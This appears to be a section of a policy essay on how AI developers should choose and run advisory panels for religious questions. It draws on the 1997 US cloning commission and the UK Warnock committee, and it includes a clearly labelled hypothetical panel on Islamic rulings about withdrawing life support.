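Being able to choose among more religious authorities matters most to people whom local ones served badly, such as a convert who lives far from any mosque or a woman whose imam will not discuss her divorce. Communities whose customs nobody has written down are heard less. Mistakes also spread further online, because a mistaken imam misleads one town, where people can confront him, while a website's error can reach many towns. A developer can reduce this harm by having its model name the source and the school behind each ruling, so that a student can take the answer to her imam and, if he disagrees, ask why.

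### When to choose again

A choice of interlocutors goes out of date just as an authority map does. A developer should record its reasons for the choice, and choose again if one of these things happens:

- It changes the base model, the training text or the sources the model can search. Ansari's developers have moved it from GPT to Claude and then to two versions of Gemini. An earlier version built on Claude gave slightly more correct answers on a test of Islamic law than one built on Gemini, but accepted false premises more than twice as often.
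- An authority dies, loses office or changes a ruling. When a *marja* dies, for example, his followers generally have to turn to a living one.
- A government takes control of a religious body or starts to punish its critics.
- A few websites come to supply most of the model's answers about a tradition, or an important one disappears.
- A religious authority launches its own chatbot or tells believers to avoid others.
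- The company enters a country or adds a language whose believers it has not consulted.
- Users start asking about something the interlocutors never discussed.
- Adherents with no connection to one another object to the same answer.

Some of these signs are easy to miss, so the developer should also set a deadline, perhaps two years ahead, for reviewing the choice even if it has noticed none of them.

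Later rounds of interviews will be harder to interpret. If an imam prepares for an interview with a chatbot, the company may record its own model's answer as the view of his tradition. Interviewers should ask each participant whether they used AI to prepare, and include some people who learned their religion from a parent or teacher and have never looked it up.

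## Choosing and running a panel: lessons from bioethics commissions

A developer that has to choose again whom to consult needs a fair way to do it. Governments have had more practice at this than technology companies, because for decades they have appointed panels on medical ethics, often to consider questions that divided religious believers. An American commission on cloning and a British committee on embryo research heard from those believers in very different ways.

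### Ninety days to consider cloning

On 23 February 1997, a newspaper revealed that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. The next day, President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of 18 advisers, to report within 90 days on the legal and ethical issues, especially the possible cloning of people. The commission responded with *Cloning Human Beings* (1997).

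Harold Shapiro, the commission's chairman and the president of Princeton University, already had a meeting planned for 13 and 14 March, and he gave most of it to cloning. On the first day the commissioners heard two Catholics, the theologian Lisa Cahill and Albert Moraczewski, a priest listed under the National Conference of Catholic Bishops. They also heard two Protestant academics, Gilbert Meilaender and Nancy Duff. The next morning they heard two rabbis who taught at Jewish universities, Elliot Dorff and Moshe Tendler, and one Muslim, Abdulaziz Sachedina of the University of Virginia.

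Shapiro, who chaired the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, had picked the speakers at short notice, with advice from others, because he respected their work. In the transcript of the first day (National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1997), he warns his colleagues that "we should not interpret the people we have invited as the representatives" of their traditions. Moments later he promises them "representatives of Islam and Judaism" for the next day. Since even the chairman lost track of the distinction, newspaper readers were unlikely to keep it in mind.

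Personal connections may have played a part, as they did in Anthropic's invitations. Sachedina taught at the same university as the ethicist James Childress, one of the commissioners. Courtney Campbell, whom the commission hired to write about religion, had earned his doctorate there.

Moraczewski told the commissioners that he would give the Church's position as he understood it from its documents, not his own view as a scientist or an academic theologian. Cahill argued from values that she thought people of any religion could share. The commissioners could therefore learn both what the Church taught and how a Catholic might reason with outsiders, but they heard only from scholars of the other traditions.

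Sachedina had to cover all of Islam. On the second day, he said that he did not officially represent Sunnis or Shia and that, to his knowledge, Muslim jurists had not yet discussed human cloning (National Bioethics Advisory Commission transcript, 1997). He still predicted "almost unanimity" among them in accepting its therapeutic uses, such as helping a married couple have children, as long as the child's lineage was clear.

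Other Muslims had already taken a harder line. *Religious Perspectives on Human Cloning* (Campbell, 1997), a paper written for the commission, reported that leading Sunni authorities in Saudi Arabia and Egypt had condemned cloning as "the work of the devil" and wanted researchers punished. They may not have had fertility treatment in mind, so Sachedina's prediction could still have been right. But the commission's report does not mention these authorities. Its chapter on religion quotes a milder remark by Sheikh Fadlallah, a Shia jurist, that the discovery had happened "because God allowed it", which it took from a news agency story headlined "Cloning should be punishable by death or amputation: Saudi cleric".

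In 1998 Ayatollah al-Sistani told believers not to invite Sachedina to lecture at religious gatherings or bring him religious questions. This does not make Sachedina's testimony on cloning wrong, but a second Muslim witness would at least have given the commissioners other testimony to compare it with.

### Ten traditions in traffic lights

The commission invited nobody to speak for Buddhists, Hindus, Orthodox Christians, Native American religions or Black churches. Campbell covered all of these in his paper. He reviewed thirty years of theological writing, attended the hearings, collected church statements, searched newspapers for religious thinkers who had commented on cloning, and interviewed many of them.

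He then gave each of ten traditions two traffic-light ratings, one for research on cloning and one for cloning a person. Judaism got amber for both, meaning society should proceed with caution under regulation. Black churches got a flashing red for research, meaning a temporary halt, and a steady red for cloning a person.

The lights let a commissioner compare ten traditions quickly, but they hide disagreement within each one. Campbell wrote that Buddhists held a notable diversity of views rather than a single view, and then gave Buddhism one amber light for human cloning. The editors of the magazine *Hinduism Today* wrote his main Hindu statement in reply to his inquiry. He warned that such a summary could oversimplify.

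*Religious Perspectives*, the chapter on religion in the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's report, concentrates on Jewish, Catholic, Protestant and Islamic views and refers readers to Campbell for others. The report therefore omits an argument that Campbell found in Black churches. These churches wanted public oversight that paid attention to race, because doctors had abused Black Americans in earlier research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The commissioners admitted in the chapter that they might not have fully understood the traditions they described.

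### A recommendation about safety

The commission reported on 9 June, about two weeks late. It asked Congress to ban creating a child by this method. The ban would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. The commissioners agreed on the ban because the method was too dangerous for the child. In the Scottish experiments, only one of 277 cloned embryos had survived to birth.

The commissioners did not agree on whether cloning a person would be wrong if it were safe, and they found religious traditions divided too. *Resistance and Meaning* (Campbell 1998) describes potential harm to the child as the only norm the commission relied on when it recommended the ban. This slightly overstates the case, since the report also cited other serious concerns that needed more debate, but safety was the only ground everybody agreed on.

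It is therefore hard to identify anything in the recommendation that depended on the seven religious witnesses. The biologist who testified earlier could have supplied the safety argument. The commission had other reasons to hear the religious witnesses. It wrote that religious traditions guide many citizens' responses to medicine, and that a policy could fail if it met widespread moral objection. These are good reasons to learn what believers think, but they don't require anyone to act on those views.

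### One theologian on a British committee

In July 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider human embryo research and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had produced its first baby four years earlier. The committee had two years to do this. Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, lists its members as doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and "a theologian". Officials had wanted a chair from outside medicine, and according to *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*, members of other professions outnumbered the doctors and scientists.

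Religion thus got one seat among many, but the theologian helped to write the recommendations, which the American witnesses could not do. Other believers could send in evidence. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that around 300 individuals and organisations with expertise did so, and that the public sent 695 letters and submissions. The committee never published this material or explained how it had used it, so a church that wrote in could not find out whether anyone had taken its argument seriously. The American commission, by contrast, met in public, and anyone can read what its witnesses said.

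The committee recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. It asked how people ought to treat embryos, and did not say when a human life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* quotes its reason, that answers to such questions are "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". Three members opposed all research on embryos, and the report includes their signed dissent. The American commissioners told the president that they could not agree on all the ethical issues, but did not say who held which view.

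Many politicians disliked the British compromise. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the first debates opposed embryo research, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*. Lord Rawlinson called the report "defective" for not dealing with the basic moral principle. Scientists then campaigned for research, and in 1990 Parliament adopted the 14-day limit and created a regulator to enforce it.

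### Whose values does a commission represent?

The sociologist John H. Evans, who wrote the chapter "Who Legitimately Speaks for Religion in Public Bioethics?" (2006), has long criticised such bodies. In his book *Playing God?* (2002) he argued that the American debate about altering human genes had narrowed. In the 1960s theologians and scientists argued about what people should aim for. Once government commissions became the main audience, bioethicists needed reasons that officials could apply to everybody. They settled on a few aims, such as respecting people's choices and avoiding harm, and mostly argued about how to achieve them. Theologians who wanted to discuss the aims themselves had less and less to contribute.

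Evans also objects that bioethicists claim to work from values the public shares without measuring what the public values. He wants social scientists to find that out first and ethicists to then work out what follows. In *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, he adds that theologians lost interest in the field or were excluded from it, "depending on your perspective". Those who stay often learn to translate their religious reasons into secular ones. The University of Münster's *Religious reasons in secular clothing?* summarises a lecture in which Evans described how religious people do this for public debate.

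The cloning inquiry fits his account well. Cahill had urged the commissioners to look beyond personal choice and immediate harm to identifiable people, and to ask what makes a good society. But they agreed on a ban because of immediate harm to identifiable children. They also wrote that they wanted to know how far religious arguments relied on premises outsiders could accept, which favours witnesses who translate their tradition's arguments for outsiders. Thirteen of the 18 commissioners worked at universities, and only Childress was a professor of religious studies.

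The best reply is that a law binds people of all religions and none, so they deserve reasons they can assess. An atheist could fairly object to a ban that rested on the belief that God made humans in his own image. An expiry date also left the deeper argument to elected politicians, who have a better claim to represent the public than a sociologist who surveys it. But safety is still not a neutral value. Campbell reports that Meilaender told the commission it is an "illusion" to think any policy recommendation can be free of assumptions about values.

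A developer can treat people differently according to what they ask, which legislators mostly cannot do. When it sets a model's default behaviour for all users, it needs widely shared reasons, much as the commission does. But when a Muslim asks what Islamic law permits, an answer translated into secular terms would leave out what she wanted to know.

### An illustrative panel on life support

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to answer this question well: "My father is on a ventilator and the doctors say he won't recover. Does Islam let us turn it off?" The panel described here is a made-up example, and no company is known to have convened one like it.

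The developer first writes down its purpose, which is to gather evidence of what Muslim authorities teach about withdrawing life support and practical advice on how to talk to a family. It is not seeking consent, and it promises never to describe the result as approved by Muslims.

It then lists the claimants, starting from an authority map for this question. They include the jurists' councils that disagreed about brain death, the Sunni schools of law, senior Shia jurists, state fatwa offices, Muslim doctors' associations, hospital chaplains, scholars of Islamic law, popular websites and families who have faced the decision. Not every claimant needs a seat on the panel, because a researcher can read the councils' rulings and a state office can send its own in writing.

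The developer allocates twelve seats by what each member can contribute. The table compares the resulting panel with twelve people the same company might find by asking its Muslim engineers for names, then asking the people they suggest for more.

| | Panel with allocated seats | Panel found through acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Jurists | 5: one from each of the four main Sunni schools and one Twelver Shia | 2 local imams, both Hanafi |
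| Hospital chaplains | 2 | 1 |
| Academics | 2: a historian of Islamic law and a sociologist who studies dying patients | 5, mostly in technology ethics |
| Relatives | 2: one who agreed to stop treatment and one who refused | 0 |
| Minority sect | 1 Ahmadi | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 4: two doctors and two engineers |

An intensive-care doctor should advise the panel with allocated seats about medical facts but does not need to be a member. Women should hold several seats, including a jurist's seat if possible.

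Even a perfectly random choice of twelve Muslims would be a poor substitute for allocated seats. If Shia make up a tenth of the world's Muslims, a low estimate, the chance that a random panel has none is

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28.

For a group that makes up one percent, it is about 0.89. Acquaintances will usually do worse than chance.

The developer asks several unconnected bodies to nominate people for each seat, checks that the nominees are qualified, and then draws lots. The draw keeps the developer from picking the most accommodating jurist, which would be a form of fatwa shopping. Chaplains and bereavement groups can help find relatives who are willing to talk.

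### What the two panels might answer

The acquaintances could probably agree quickly that Islam permits a family to turn off a ventilator when doctors say treatment is futile. Many Sunni jurists would accept this, because they do not consider treatment a duty when it is unlikely to help. In the late 1980s, a Saudi fatwa committee allowed doctors to withhold resuscitation if three of them agreed it would be useless. But al-Sistani holds that a patient whose heart still beats is alive, so a family that follows him may get a stricter answer from his office. If the family relied on the chatbot, it might not learn this until after the patient had died.

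A Twelver jurist on the panel would probably catch the mistake at the first meeting. The historian might add that the user has not said whether her father is brain-dead or dying with some brain function, and that jurists treat the two cases differently. A chaplain might point out that relatives in this position often fear they are killing the patient. The relative who refused to stop treatment might object to any wording that made refusal sound ignorant.

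The chatbot might then begin its answer with a few words of sympathy. It would explain that many Sunni jurists allow a family to stop treatment that can no longer help, but that some authorities, especially Shia ones, are stricter. It would ask which scholar or school the family follows. It would also suggest that she ask the doctors whether her father is brain-dead and how long the decision can wait, and that she ask the hospital for a Muslim chaplain.

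The developer should not assume that the panel with allocated seats has done better. It can show both panels' answers, unlabelled, to jurists and bereaved families who sat on neither panel and ask them what is wrong with each.

The panel should not vote on what Islam permits, because a majority of twelve people has no authority to decide that. Each jurist has the last word on how the answer describes his own school, and the Ahmadi member on what Ahmadis teach. The developer decides the final wording and takes responsibility for it.

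### Pay, secrecy and dissent

The developer should pay all twelve members the same daily rate and publish it, because a widow who describes the worst week of her life contributes as much as a jurist. Some scholars will not accept a fee from an AI company, and they should be able to claim only their expenses.

This panel doesn't need the nondisclosure agreements that Anthropic asked many of its guests to sign, because it can work with a model that is already public. If a later question involves unreleased research, an agreement can cover that research, but members should always be free to tell anyone what they recommended and to criticise the result. The developer should publish the members' names, except those of the relatives and of anyone whom publicity could endanger, such as an Ahmadi with family in Pakistan.

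Members should serve two-year terms, with half of them leaving each year, and should not serve two terms in a row. An adviser who stays for a decade may come to depend on the fee or the staff's friendship. If everyone were replaced at once, the new members would have nobody to tell them which suggestions the company had ignored.

Any member who disagrees with the final answer should be able to publish a signed page of dissent beside it, as the three dissenting members of the Warnock committee did. The developer should also publish its reasons, including which advice it rejected and why. Because the evidence given to the Warnock committee was unpublished, Hammond Browning (2015) was still examining it more than thirty years later in *Ethics, embryos and evidence*.

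Adherents who are not on the panel also need a way to object, such as a public comment session. At the commission's 1997 hearings, an animal-welfare campaigner interrupted to ask why nobody had invited people like her. Shapiro offered her a place in the public comment session that afternoon, and suspended the meeting when she would not stop.

A developer can put a button for objections beside the chatbot's answer and have someone outside the product team reply within a month. If an objector supplies a ruling that the answer misdescribes, the developer should correct the answer immediately. Broader disagreements can wait for the panel's next meeting. A public list of objections and replies would let other adherents see whether the developer had handled the objections honestly.

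### Cost, fringe views and deadlock

Paying twelve members $1,000 a day for six days each would cost $72,000. Travel, interpreters and a researcher might add $80,000, for a total of about $150,000. A large AI company can easily afford that for a question on which a mistake may lead a family to make an irreversible decision. It could not sensibly do the same for every question, since a hundred questions in each of ten traditions would cost about $150 million.

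The developer should therefore keep panels for questions on which authorities disagree and a wrong answer does serious harm. It can group related questions, so that the same panel also considers feeding tubes and organ donation. Researchers working from authority maps and published rulings can handle most of the rest. Companies could share a panel and its costs, and small developers could use the published results for free.

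Some Muslims will object that the panel gives fringe views too much weight. The Ahmadi member holds 8 percent of the seats, while Ahmadis are probably one percent of the world's Muslims or fewer. This would distort the result if the panel voted, but that member can only correct what the model says about Ahmadis. If Ahmadi teaching on ventilators matches the Hanafi position, the seat will not change the answer.

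The objection is stronger when applied to the answer itself. A user who reads a list of five positions may assume that Muslims are evenly divided among them. The answer should therefore include a rough description of who follows each position, and leave out any that no community follows.

Both commissions gave useful advice without settling the deepest question, which answers the last objection, that people who disagree this deeply will never reach a decision. Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit without deciding when life begins, and Shapiro's commission proposed a ban without deciding whether safe cloning would be wrong. The developer can also set a deadline and announce beforehand what it will do if the panel misses it, such as stating the main positions and referring the family to its own scholar. Ninety days should be enough here, because jurists have been writing about ventilators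 since the 1980s, whereas in 1997 they had had three weeks to think about Dolly.
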